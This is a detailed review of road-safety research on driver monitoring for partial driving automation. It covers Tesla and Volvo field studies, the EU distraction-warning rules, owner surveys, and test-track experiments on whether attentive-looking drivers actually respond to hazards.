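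In 52 percent of the initial alerts with usable footage, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Mueller and colleagues counted any touch, even a resting hand, so not all of these drivers were ready to steer. But Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, so about half of these alerts reminded drivers to do something they were already doing.

The share of alerts that went to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from 80 percent in the first week to 43 percent in the fourth. Combining these percentages with the rates in the table gives a rough breakdown of the 26 percent rise in alerts. Alerts to drivers with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while alerts to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190.

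The sensor may have contributed to this shift. During the first week, a new driver who held the wheel as instructed would often have received an alert anyway, and a small nudge would have ended it. Holding the wheel therefore had little benefit over letting go and nudging it when the light flashed. However, the drivers may instead have come to trust the steering, and the study could not separate the two explanations because it had no group with a touch sensor.

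A touch sensor would have prevented about half of the initial alerts, but it would also have missed some drivers who probably needed an alert. Among escalated alerts with usable footage, 67 percent began with a hand already on the wheel, and drivers spent nearly half of the time around escalated alerts on something unrelated to driving. A torque sensor may alert a driver who is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, but only because his hand is too still. An attentive driver with the same light touch gets the same alert.

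### The sixteen lockouts

Sixteen alerts escalated to the slowdown and lockout. One driver had 12 of them, another had two, and two more had one each. The other ten drivers had none. Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. The researchers take this as a sign that lockouts deter misuse. The trend may well be real, but it depends mostly on one driver, and nobody knows how that driver would have behaved with alerts alone. Escalated alerts that stopped short of a lockout also fell, from 29 in the first week to 8 in the fourth, so the drop in lockouts may be part of a broader change in how drivers responded to alerts. Testing whether penalties deter misuse would require comparing drivers who face them with drivers who don't.

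Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot on again after a lockout, and two of them did so within two seconds at least once. They may have missed the notice or not understood that the lockout lasted for the rest of the trip. A penalty that drivers misunderstand can still keep them from using the automation, but they learn less from it about why they lost access.

The researchers had enough usable footage to judge hand position in only nine of the lockouts and gaze in only five. In eight of those nine, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first alert appeared.

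### Volvo drivers before and after software updates

The growth in secondary activity does not seem to be limited to Tesla drivers. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) followed ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that also checked for hands by measuring torque on the steering wheel. The longer the drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

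IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) now opens with a correction, because the researchers found mistakes in how they had classified the video and had to redo the classification. According to the correction, drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start. A later paper using a reworked version of the same data also reports an odds ratio of 17, but that figure compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. In that paper, the change over time was closer to tenfold.

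Hands-off driving remained rare even after the tenfold increase. These drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2 percent in the last two. Together, the ten drivers used the system for only about an hour in the last two weeks, so the second figure represents less than four minutes of footage.

The later paper, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), added two more groups, comparing 29 drivers who used the same two cars between 2016 and 2019. Volvo dealers updated the software twice in that period, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the lane centering active in more places. Group C drove after the second, which added a red icon and repeated, more urgent sounds to the hands-on-wheel alerts.

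The main measure was visual-manual activity, which means tasks that take a hand and usually the eyes, such as handling a phone, operating the car's controls, eating or grooming. The data cover only motorway-type roads. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the first two weeks and the second is for the last two.

| Group | Drivers | Hours with Pilot Assist | Time on visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist | Time on visual-manual activity in manual driving |
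|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B | 10 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C | 9 | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. Group C spent about a third of the time on visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist from the beginning. In the last two weeks, the overall difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving was statistically significant only in group B, although group A did handle phones significantly more with Pilot Assist.

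Group C had the updates with stronger alerts and was the most distracted, but it also differed from the other groups in ways that make it hard to judge whether the alerts worked. The researchers recruited group C under a different rule, based on weekly motorway mileage, and these drivers spent at least twice as long on motorways as either of the other groups. Their training also emphasized the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B heard more about where it worked and its limitations. Any of these differences could have made group C readier to use Pilot Assist and to do other things while using it. In the journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan and colleagues suggest that regular driving in conditions where the system works well may explain why group C adapted so soon.

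The second update may have had a narrower effect, shortening the periods when drivers had both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, these periods averaged about 4 seconds in group C, compared with 11 seconds in group A. Volvo representatives told the researchers that they would expect shorter periods, partly because the new alerts were harder to miss and partly because the updated system let drivers steer more without switching off the lane centering. Even if the update caused the difference, group C drivers still spent a third of the time on other tasks.

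Group B gives the clearest evidence that drivers can hold the wheel without attending to the road. Its drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for practically all of their time with Pilot Assist, so even a perfect hand sensor would have flagged almost none of it. In the last two weeks, they spent a quarter of that time on visual-manual activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar tasks. But the last two weeks amount to only about 36 minutes of driving, so a few long meals could account for much of the difference.

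All three groups chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver may turn it on in order to eat breakfast, in which case the automation didn't cause all of the distraction. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, 30 drivers had to leave the automation off one day each week. This allows a fairer comparison because the drivers did not pick the day.

### Evasion or useful learning

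Mueller and colleagues proposed that drivers might learn when attention reminders will start. They cite Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles*, as evidence that people can develop an internal timer for these reminders after even fairly brief exposure. Drivers who knew the timing could let their attention lapse more often but return before the alerts became unpleasant. This should produce more initial alerts and fewer escalated ones, and the data showed both.

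The evidence that drivers learned the exact timing is weaker. If they had, they could have nudged the wheel just before the first alert and would have seen fewer initial alerts over the month, but they saw more. They seem more likely to have learned that the silent phase had no consequences and used the alert itself as a cue. Some may also have learned to nudge in advance, but the data began with alerts, so it would not include nudges that prevented them.

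Drivers' reactions fit this explanation. Mueller and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people learned to respond more quickly, and initial alerts did end about 0.4 seconds sooner in the fourth week than in the first. But drivers who had both hands off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both weeks. Those who let go again after the alert ended did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in the fourth week.

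IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) contains two readings of these results. In one, David Harkey, the institute's president, emphasizes that drivers whom the alerts have trained to think "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do exactly that. On this reading, drivers satisfied the check while defeating its purpose. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which Tesla owners admitted to deceiving the sensors, but most drivers in the Tesla trial had no need to, because a real nudge was all the system required.

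Mueller is more optimistic. She argues in the same release that escalating alerts are very effective at changing behaviour, and that better safeguards are now needed so that this change leads to more attentive driving. If drivers can learn the limits of a weak rule within weeks, they should be able to learn the limits of a stronger rule too.

The data support the first reading more directly. Drivers did more of what the alerts should have discouraged, and most continued after nudging the wheel. The fall in escalated alerts shows that drivers will change their behaviour to avoid a loud warning and the loss of Autopilot. But the optimistic reading also assumes that a different rule would make them watch the road, and the study can't show this because every driver in it faced the same kind of rule. Drivers might instead learn to satisfy a new rule with as little attention as possible.

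It is also uncertain whether the drivers became less safe. Longer lapses of attention are more likely to lead to a crash, so replacing a few long ones with many short ones could reduce the danger. But as IIHS points out, short lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. One month of driving by fourteen people is far too little to settle the question with crash data.

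Drivers using Autopilot found that they could cancel an initial alert by nudging the wheel, without further consequence. At the fourth week's rate, a driver travelling at 70 mph would set off an alert like this about every two and a half minutes. Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the alerts earlier, escalating faster, and taking into account how many alerts a driver has already set off on the trip, how far those alerts escalated, and what the driver did afterwards. A driver who kept nudging the wheel and going back to his phone would then eventually face consequences, provided that the car could tell he had gone back to it, which a torque sensor cannot do.

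## Gaze cameras, escalating warnings and lockouts

A camera facing the driver can detect whether he looks back at the road after nudging the wheel or returns to his phone, which a torque sensor cannot do. *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), an evaluation by the American motoring organization AAA, classes systems with such a camera as direct monitoring and systems that use only steering-wheel input as indirect. The direction of a driver's eyes is still only a proxy for attention, but it is a closer proxy than torque, and a driver cannot satisfy the camera by pressing a knee against the wheel.

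### From a face to a timer

Suppose a driver on a motorway is reading a message on a phone lying on his right knee. Small lamps near the gaze camera shine near-infrared light, which he can't see, on his face, and the camera records the reflection many times a second. Software finds landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose, then fits them to a three-dimensional model of a head to work out the head pose, meaning where the head is and which way it points. It then locates the pupils, works out how far the eyes have turned within the head, and combines this with the head pose to get the line of gaze.

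The system traces the driver's line of sight to where it meets a surface in a stored map of the cabin. In this example, the line ends at the driver's knee, in a zone that counts as away from the road, so a timer starts. If his gaze stays in that zone until the timer reaches its limit, the car issues a warning.

How much a small error in the gaze angle matters depends on where the driver is looking. On a surface 70 cm from the eyes, an error of 5 degrees moves the estimated point by about 6 cm. This makes little difference at the driver's knee, but it could lead the system to mistake the bottom of the windscreen for the top of the dashboard. Fifty metres ahead, the same error is more than 4 metres, wider than a motorway lane. A camera with that error could show that a driver was facing the traffic but not which car he was looking at.

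When the software can't find the pupils, it has to rely on head pose. A technical document from the European Commission calls head pose a rough estimate of gaze that can give the wrong direction, and describes a compromise in which the system tracks the eyes when it can and uses cruder measures only when it can't. A driver with a phone on his knee can read a message by lowering his eyes and barely moving his head, and a system that measures only head pose will count him as watching the road.

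Sunglasses can force this fallback. Some dark lenses let near-infrared light through, so the camera still detects the pupils, while others block or reflect it. Low sun can be a bigger problem than darkness, because the camera has its own lamps to light the face at night. Sunlight may overpower those lamps and cast hard shadows across the face.

The choice of timer matters as much as the camera. A timer that restarts whenever the driver looks back at the road will detect one long glance away but not a series of shorter ones. A timer that adds up the time spent looking away over, say, the last half-minute would detect the series, but would also warn a driver who keeps checking the map before a complicated junction.

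### The European limits

The European Union requires new cars to have an Advanced Driver Distraction Warning system, which detects when a driver has looked away for too long and warns them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023) gives 7 July 2024 as the start date. The requirement first covered newly approved types of vehicle and has covered all new cars since 7 July 2026.

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has looked into the monitored zone for 3.5 seconds. From 20 km/h up to 50, the limit is 6 seconds. Both limits may rise by 1.5 seconds in "non-nominal" situations, when something about the driver, the car or the surroundings affects the system but stays within a range the manufacturer has declared. Sunglasses are a likely example.

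| Speed | Normal limit | Distance covered | Extended limit | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 s | 33 m | 7.5 s | 42 m |
| Just under 50 km/h | 6 s | 83 m | 7.5 s | 104 m |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 s | 49 m | 5 s | 69 m |
| 110 km/h | 3.5 s | 107 m | 5 s | 153 m |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 s | 126 m | 5 s | 181 m |

Because the time limit drops at 50 km/h, a car just below that speed can travel much further before the warning than a car at the threshold. The limits are still far stricter than the older hands-on rule, under which the first warning came after 15 seconds, but they are lenient by the standard of crash research. The European Commission document reports that glances away from the road of more than two seconds significantly increase crash risk. At 130 km/h, a car covers 72 metres in two seconds and another 54 before it reaches the legal time limit. A two-second limit, however,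 would interrupt many drivers who were reading a road name off the navigation screen.

By default, the monitored zone starts 30 degrees below the driver's eye level. It excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10-degree margin around them, the roof, and everything more than 55 degrees to either side. These exclusions help drivers check a mirror or look over a shoulder without being warned. But a phone held 60 cm in front of the driver has to be about 35 cm below eye level before it enters the zone, so looking at one propped high on the steering wheel may never start the timer. Manufacturers can choose to add some of the excluded areas to the zone.

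Repeated short glances are a bigger gap in the rules. Under the annexes, a flaw in the image or a very brief look out of the zone and back must not restart the timer. But the manufacturer decides how brief, and the required minimum is only 50 milliseconds, roughly the length of one rapid eye movement. A driver who repeatedly looks at his lap for three seconds and then at the road for half a second spends about 86 percent of his time looking down. In a car with the minimum tolerance, he never gets a warning, because each glance up restarts the timer. A car that warned drivers after a total of 10 seconds of looking down in any 30-second period would alert him during his fourth look. The annexes permit extra strategies of this kind but don't require them.

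The most important provision for partial automation lets a car switch the distraction warning off automatically while another system is steering and controlling its speed, as long as that system has "an appropriate driver monitoring system" of its own. The annexes don't define "appropriate". A driver may therefore have a 3.5-second limit while steering and a different one after switching on lane centering, when there is less reason to look up.

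Drivers can also turn the warning off. The manufacturer chooses whether they can disable the sound and light, the whole system, or both, and everything comes back on the next time they start the car. Drivers who want to avoid monitoring must therefore turn it off again on every trip. This small effort is a kind of engineered friction, but it does nothing to keep them attentive once the warning is off.

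### What the approval test leaves out

To be approved, a car must pass a spot check with at least one test driver, who by default has no glasses, hat, mask or beard. The driver looks at up to 14 places in the cabin, including each knee, the gear shifter and the infotainment display, once at 20–35 km/h and once at 50–65 km/h. Each look is a single uninterrupted stare after at least 15 seconds of attentive driving. If the car misses a look, the tester may repeat it twice, and the car fails if it misses both repeats.

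Passing the test shows that the car can detect an obvious stare by someone whose face is easy to read, but it shows little about drivers who wear sunglasses or glance up every three seconds. To fill part of this gap, manufacturers must document repeated tests with a representative group of drivers and declare the system's limitations. The car must show a failure warning if a driver tapes over the camera, but a note in the written instructions is enough if a hat or the light temporarily hides too much of the driver's face.

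A manufacturer can lose approval if its system misses a stare, but the rule sets no numerical limit on false alarms. The annexes require manufacturers to minimize false alarms under real driving conditions, yet the spot check doesn't count how often an attentive driver gets a warning. Manufacturers still have a commercial reason to avoid annoying their customers, and the long time limits also reduce false alarms, since a momentary misreading won't last 3.5 seconds.

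False alarms matter because drivers judge a warning by how often it is right. Suppose a man drives for an hour a day in a car that wrongly warns him once an hour and correctly warns him once a week, when he stares at his lap for four seconds. Seven of his eight weekly warnings are false. He would have good reason to switch the system off, even if the camera judged him correctly for more than 99 percent of his driving time.

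These choices may soon affect drivers outside Europe. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that in March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU text.

### What drivers do under a gaze camera

In hands-free systems, a gaze camera lets carmakers require drivers to watch the road without also requiring them to hold the wheel. General Motors' Super Cruise, for example, allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions and uses a camera to determine where they are looking. If the camera keeps drivers' eyes on the road, they should do fewer tasks that require long looks elsewhere.

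For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2023), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 American car owners in 2021. About 200 regularly used Super Cruise, 202 Tesla's Autopilot, and 202 the first version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checks with a steering-wheel sensor. The owners reported which activities they did at least sometimes with the automation on and with it off. In each pair of percentages, the first is with the automation on.

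| Activity | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the road for more than a few seconds | 54, 12 | 22, 10 | 44, 19 |
| Texting | 49, 14 | 19, 10 | 44, 18 |
| Grooming | 38, 9 | 11, 6 | 20, 9 |
| Watching videos | 5, 4 | 9, 4 | 20, 8 |
| Reading a book, magazine or newspaper | 3, 3 | 6, 4 | 18, 5 |

Super Cruise users texted far more with the automation on, but hardly any watched videos or read. One would expect this pattern from a camera that times glances, because people can text in short glances, whereas a film or a book invites longer ones. The camera may therefore prevent the longest lapses but still allow many shorter ones.

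Differences between the two groups of owners could also explain the pattern. Sixty-one percent of the Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31 percent of the Autopilot users, and the Super Cruise users watched fewer videos even with the automation off. The survey method may have contributed too. Interviewers telephoned 90 percent of the Super Cruise users but only a third of the Autopilot users, and people may be less willing to admit to an interviewer by phone that they watch videos while driving. It is also unclear how often drivers did these things, since "at least sometimes" could mean texting once a month or every day.

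In the survey, 53 percent of users of Super Cruise, which is hands-free and has a gaze camera, said they were comfortable not watching the road while the system drove, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of ProPILOT Assist users. These results do not support the idea that a gaze camera teaches drivers that they have to supervise. Being allowed to let go of the wheel may lead drivers to overestimate what the car can do, though Mueller and colleagues could not separate this effect from differences between the three groups of owners. If the effect exists, the camera has to counteract an impression that the hands-free design creates.

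Hands-free design does not explain everything either, because Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users answered very differently even though both systems required hands on the wheel. The systems differ in that ProPILOT Assist has cooperative steering, whereas Autopilot's lane centering switches off when the driver steers. Also, 38 percent of ProPILOT Assist users had never had an attention reminder or did not recall one.

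Tesla's monitoring was changing while the survey was under way. In 2021, according to Mueller and colleagues, Tesla began using a camera on certain models to check where drivers were looking. The 2020 Model 3s in the month-long field study lacked this check, even though some ran 2022 software, so Tesla seems to have introduced it on some cars before others. "Autopilot" therefore referred to both systems that monitored drivers' eyes and systems that did not. The survey's Tesla owners had cars from model years 2015 to 2021, so their answers cover both kinds of system, though most of the cars probably monitored only steering-wheel torque.

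Adding a camera can make monitoring stricter or looser. If a car requires hands on the wheel as well as eyes on the road, a driver who looks at a phone with one hand on the wheel no longer passes. If the car requires only eyes on the road, it still catches that driver, but it also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may make them slightly slower to steer when they need to.

### Getting through to a driver who is looking away

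Detecting distraction helps only if the driver notices the warning. *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use* (Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino, 2021) recommends reminders that escalate across several senses, followed by countermeasures for drivers who keep ignoring them.

A dashboard warning light does not help a driver who is looking at a phone. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, but it competes with music and conversation, and every passenger hears it. A vibration in the seat is private and hard to miss, while one in the steering wheel is useless when the driver's hands are in his lap, as hands-free systems allow.

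Mueller and colleagues' study of Tesla drivers cites research showing that people are more likely to respond when a car uses more of these channels at once. Similarly, in track experiments for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, the most effective ways of handing control back to drivers at Levels 2 and 3 included a non-visual signal.

Most designers start with a gentle warning, even if using several channels at once works better, because it annoys people less and lowers the risk that a startled driver will swerve or brake hard. It also lets an attentive driver whom the car has misjudged correct the mistake when only a small icon has appeared. But a gentle start delays the stronger warnings, and at 110 km/h the car travels 31 metres during each second of a silent opening phase.

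The EU rule leaves less room for a silent first warning than the Tesla sequence did. The car must warn the driver visually and also by sound, vibration or both, and the warning counts as started only when the driver can hear or feel it. The manufacturer may then intensify it until the driver looks up. The annexes also let the warning depend on earlier events and on the driver's behaviour, so a manufacturer could make the response to the fifth lapse of a trip harsher than the response to the first, as Mueller and colleagues suggested for Autopilot. The annexes do not require this, or any consequence beyond the warning itself.

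### When the driver doesn't respond

Some drivers ignore every warning. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2017 test-track study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green as evidence that some people stay disengaged long enough to require last-resort measures. In the Tesla field study, four of the 14 drivers stayed disengaged that long on public roads, one of them repeatedly.

At this point, some cars pulse the brakes, which the driver feels wherever he is looking. If this fails, the car may slow to a crawl or stop, usually with lane centering still on. Slowing reduces the force of a collision with anything ahead and may prompt a driver who has ignored the alerts to take over. Some cars also make an emergency call, to limit how long they are exposed to other traffic.

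The danger is that a driver coming from behind will hit the stopped car. A driver who approaches at 110 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 124 metres to stop. He may take longer to react than that, because people don't expect to find a stationary car on a motorway. He may also be supervising partial automation.

Switching the automation off is no safer if nobody is steering. On a straight road at 110 km/h, a car pointing half a degree away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about 27 cm every second. With 80 cm to spare on each side, it would cross the line in three seconds. A controlled stop in the lane is clearly better than this if the driver has fainted, but if he is deliberately ignoring the alerts, the slowdown puts other people at risk in order to make him take over. The system may be unable to distinguish the two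 cases before it has to act. This is a strong reason to get a response earlier in the sequence and to reserve the slowdown for drivers who can't respond.

A lockout avoids the hazard to other traffic if it begins after the driver has taken control. It also requires the driver to steer afterwards, which no warning can do.

### Which measures drivers dislike

In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, few drivers minded attention reminders. Among those who had experienced one, 18 percent of Super Cruise users, 18 percent of ProPILOT Assist users and 22 percent of Autopilot users had been at least somewhat annoyed. In all three groups, 56 to 57 percent of drivers called reminders extremely helpful for getting people to pay attention.

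Lockouts were less popular. Of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users who reported one, 54 percent had been at least somewhat annoyed. People also thought better of lockouts in theory than in practice:

| Percentage who called lockouts extremely helpful | Super Cruise | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 45 | 43 |
| Users who reported having had one | 39 | 32 |

A measure has to be unpleasant to deter anyone, so the annoyance is partly a sign that lockouts work as intended. The mildness of the reminders may be a weakness for the same reason. Most drivers who had received a reminder had been doing something else at the time, and Mueller and colleagues asked them whether reminders had changed how often they did such things:

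| Reported effect of reminders on secondary activities | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do them less often | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Do them more often | 10% | 10% | 19% |

Super Cruise users, who had the gaze camera, were the least likely to report an improvement. The comparison is rough because the list of activities included talking to passengers and making hands-free calls, which drivers have little reason to give up after a reminder. But this does not easily explain why some drivers did more of the listed activities. About half of all respondents felt extremely safe knowing that the car would alert an inattentive driver. Drivers who trust the alert may feel freer to look away, so the safeguard may encourage some of the behaviour it should prevent. Mueller and colleagues did not test this explanation.

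Evasion seems to have been less common. Two percent of the Super Cruise users and 6 percent of each of the other groups said they had done something to stop the reminders so they could carry on with what they were doing. Their methods included briefly touching the wheel and strapping a water bottle to it. Some drivers may not have admitted this to a researcher, so the true figures may be higher. The Super Cruise figure may be lower because a camera is harder to fool than a wheel sensor, or only because drivers who were allowed to let go of the wheel had less to evade.

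### Penalties that miss their target

A lockout can teach a driver something only if he knows what he did wrong. In the survey, 44 percent of Super Cruise users and 39 percent of Autopilot users said their automation had at some point switched off and could not be turned back on. Many could give a reason, most commonly distraction or having their hands off the wheel. Two Super Cruise users had let go of the wheel to pick up food they had dropped.

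But 20 people described events unrelated to misuse, such as bad weather, roadworks or a lost data connection. One blamed sun glare on the driver-facing camera. Seven thought they had been locked out when the automation had only paused or switched off because they steered or pressed the accelerator. The headline percentages therefore overstate the number of lockouts for inattention, and some drivers mistook an ordinary limitation of the system for a punishment.

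Nine Autopilot users said they were locked out with their hands on the wheel because the sensor failed to detect them. Some may have been making excuses, but the field study found that the same sensor alerted drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. A driver who loses the automation for the rest of the trip despite doing what the car asked learns that the sensor is unreliable. Harsher consequences therefore require more accurate sensing. Mueller and colleagues similarly warn that a carmaker who follows only some of their design recommendations may make disengagement more dangerous.

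Annoyed drivers may also stop using a system, and whether this matters depends on which system it is. A driver who stops using the distraction warning loses a safeguard but still faces the same distractions, while one who stops using partial automation mainly loses comfort. The survey paper describes the evidence that partial automation improves safety as mixed, so its disuse should worry carmakers more than road-safety researchers.

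Lockouts are harder to defend for drivers who are falling asleep. A driver who has been texting has to steer again once the automation is off, and the car will drift if he looks down for long. But a sleepy driver loses help with staying in his lane when he is least able to manage without it. The car would do better to keep his steering support on and urge him to stop at the next safe place. To do that, it would have to distinguish closed eyes from eyes on a phone, which the EU's distraction rule doesn't require the camera to do.

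## Whether hands on the wheel and eyes on the road mean readiness to act

Wheel sensors and gaze cameras are useful only if a driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead will also act when the automation fails. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track in Sweden. They had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that drove almost faultlessly for half an hour, then put an obstacle in its lane. Of the 76 drivers whose car did not respond to the obstacle, 21 hit it while looking at it.

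### Three experiments on a test track

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 and followed a second XC90, which a robot drove at 70 km/h, slowing to about 50 km/h in some bends. There was no other traffic. None of the participants worked on automation or as a test driver. The researchers told them to supervise the car and said they could steer or brake whenever they wanted.

After 30 minutes, the cars came to either a filled garbage bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could see it briefly from a bend, more than ten seconds away, before the lead car hid it again. The lead car then swerved around it, leaving the driver about three seconds and 60 metres to react.

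| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | The car could drive itself for the whole trip, but they should supervise it | None | Inflatable car | Braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | A two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | Look at the road | Garbage bag | None |
| 3 | 60 | Half an hour of classroom training, with videos of situations the car could not handle | Look at the road; half of the drivers also had to hold the wheel | Inflatable car or garbage bag | None |

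Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers in Experiment 1 looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and the longest look away lasted almost 40 seconds. One driver was asleep when the car braked for the obstacle, and then pressed the accelerator when asked to press the brake. Only one driver steered before the car began to brake. The car stopped for the others, so it is unknown how many of them would have crashed.

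In Experiment 2, a message appeared if drivers looked away for 3.4 seconds straight, or for most of a 12-second period. If they kept looking away, an icon turned red and the car gently slowed. Experiment 3 added sounds. Drivers who had to hold the wheel also got a message after 5 seconds with their hands off it, and a sound after 10.

An experimenter in the back seat, not a sensor, triggered these reminders by watching the driver on video and applying the rules. A person can misjudge when 3.4 seconds have passed, but won't mistake a knee on the wheel for a hand or lose track of a driver's eyes behind sunglasses. The experiments therefore show what a check on hands and eyes can achieve when the sensing is about as good as it can be.

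The check succeeded in keeping drivers' eyes on the road. Nobody in Experiment 2 looked away for more than 8 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent in Experiment 1. Experiment 2 also had better instructions, which may explain some of the improvement.

### The 21 crashes

The headline figure of 28 percent is 21 crashes among the 76 drivers in Experiments 2 and 3. The 30 drivers in Experiment 1 don't belong in the denominator, since their car braked for them. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 39 percent, and the figure pools five small groups:

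| Instructions | Obstacle | Had to hold the wheel | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Garbage bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Garbage bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Inflatable car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Garbage bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Inflatable car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

The differences between these groups are no larger than chance would produce. Even the classroom training seems to have had little effect, although it taught drivers that the car did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer.

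Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an "expectation mismatch". The driver sees the obstacle but expects the car to handle it, so he waits and realizes too late that it won't. Drivers who crashed afterwards rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the others averaged 3.8. Several pointed out that the car had made no mistakes until then. It had slowed down properly behind the lead car for half an hour, and this experience seems to have influenced them more than the training did.

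One earlier failure did not correct drivers' expectation either. Halfway through Experiment 2, the car drifted into the next lane, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag.

The explanation is plausible, but the drivers who crashed had watched the road less steadily beforehand, even though they were looking at the obstacle at the end. In Experiment 3, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who did not crash. Some of those who crashed may therefore have had less time to understand what was happening.

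Eleven of the 21 drivers said they had not noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, or were unsure whether they had, although their eyes had been pointing towards it while it was visible. They may have looked without seeing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what would happen. A gaze camera would have classed them as attentive in either case.

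The third complication is that some drivers may not have tried very hard. Two of the five who hit the bag in Experiment 2 had decided not to intervene, and some comments suggested that hitting something in a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous. On a real road, too, a driver might reasonably prefer running over a bag to swerving. But in Experiment 3, 8 of 30 drivers hit the bag and 8 of 30 hit the inflatable car, so the choice of a bag does not explain the result.

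### What holding the wheel changed

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the videos of the same 76 drivers. They noted when each driver first showed surprise (a change of expression or a movement such as craning the neck), put a hand on the wheel, began to steer and pressed the brake. The paper shows where the delay arose, but it is not an independent confirmation because it uses the same drivers.

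The table gives median times before the car reached the obstacle. The comparison of hands covers only Experiment 3, in which all drivers had the same training. The comparison of trust covers both experiments but leaves out four drivers with middling ratings, none of whom crashed.

| | Hands free | Hands required | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
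| Hand on the wheel, if not there already | – | – | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Start of steering | 1.6 s | 1.3 s | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Crashes | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 26 | 21 of 46 |

Of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel, 28 were doing so 13.5 seconds before the obstacle. But they steered no sooner than the drivers with free hands, and 9 of them crashed. Seven of those nine had a hand on the wheel in the last 15 seconds.

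With 30 drivers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in crashes runs from about 15 percentage points fewer with hands on the wheel to 28 points more. A reduction of 15 points would have prevented well over half of the crashes, so requiring hands on the wheel may still help, although the data rule out that it prevents all of them.

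Still, the timings suggest that moving a hand to the wheel did not cause the delay. Most drivers had shown surprise about six seconds before they steered. The lead car hid the obstacle for much of that time, so they were not hesitating the whole time. But drivers facing the inflatable car showed surprise two seconds earlier than those facing the bag, presumably because the car was bigger, yet they did not steer significantly earlier.

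Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Braking was rare even among the drivers who avoided the obstacle, with only 6 using the pedal.

Every driver who crashed reported high trust in the car. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so hitting the obstacle without responding may have led some to rate it higher, and swerving in time may have led others to rate it lower. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association, not proof that trust caused the crashes.

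Even among the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the obstacle. They seemed to show surprise earlier than those who crashed, though the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Trusting drivers may tend to wait, so that those who also notice the obstacle late run out of time.

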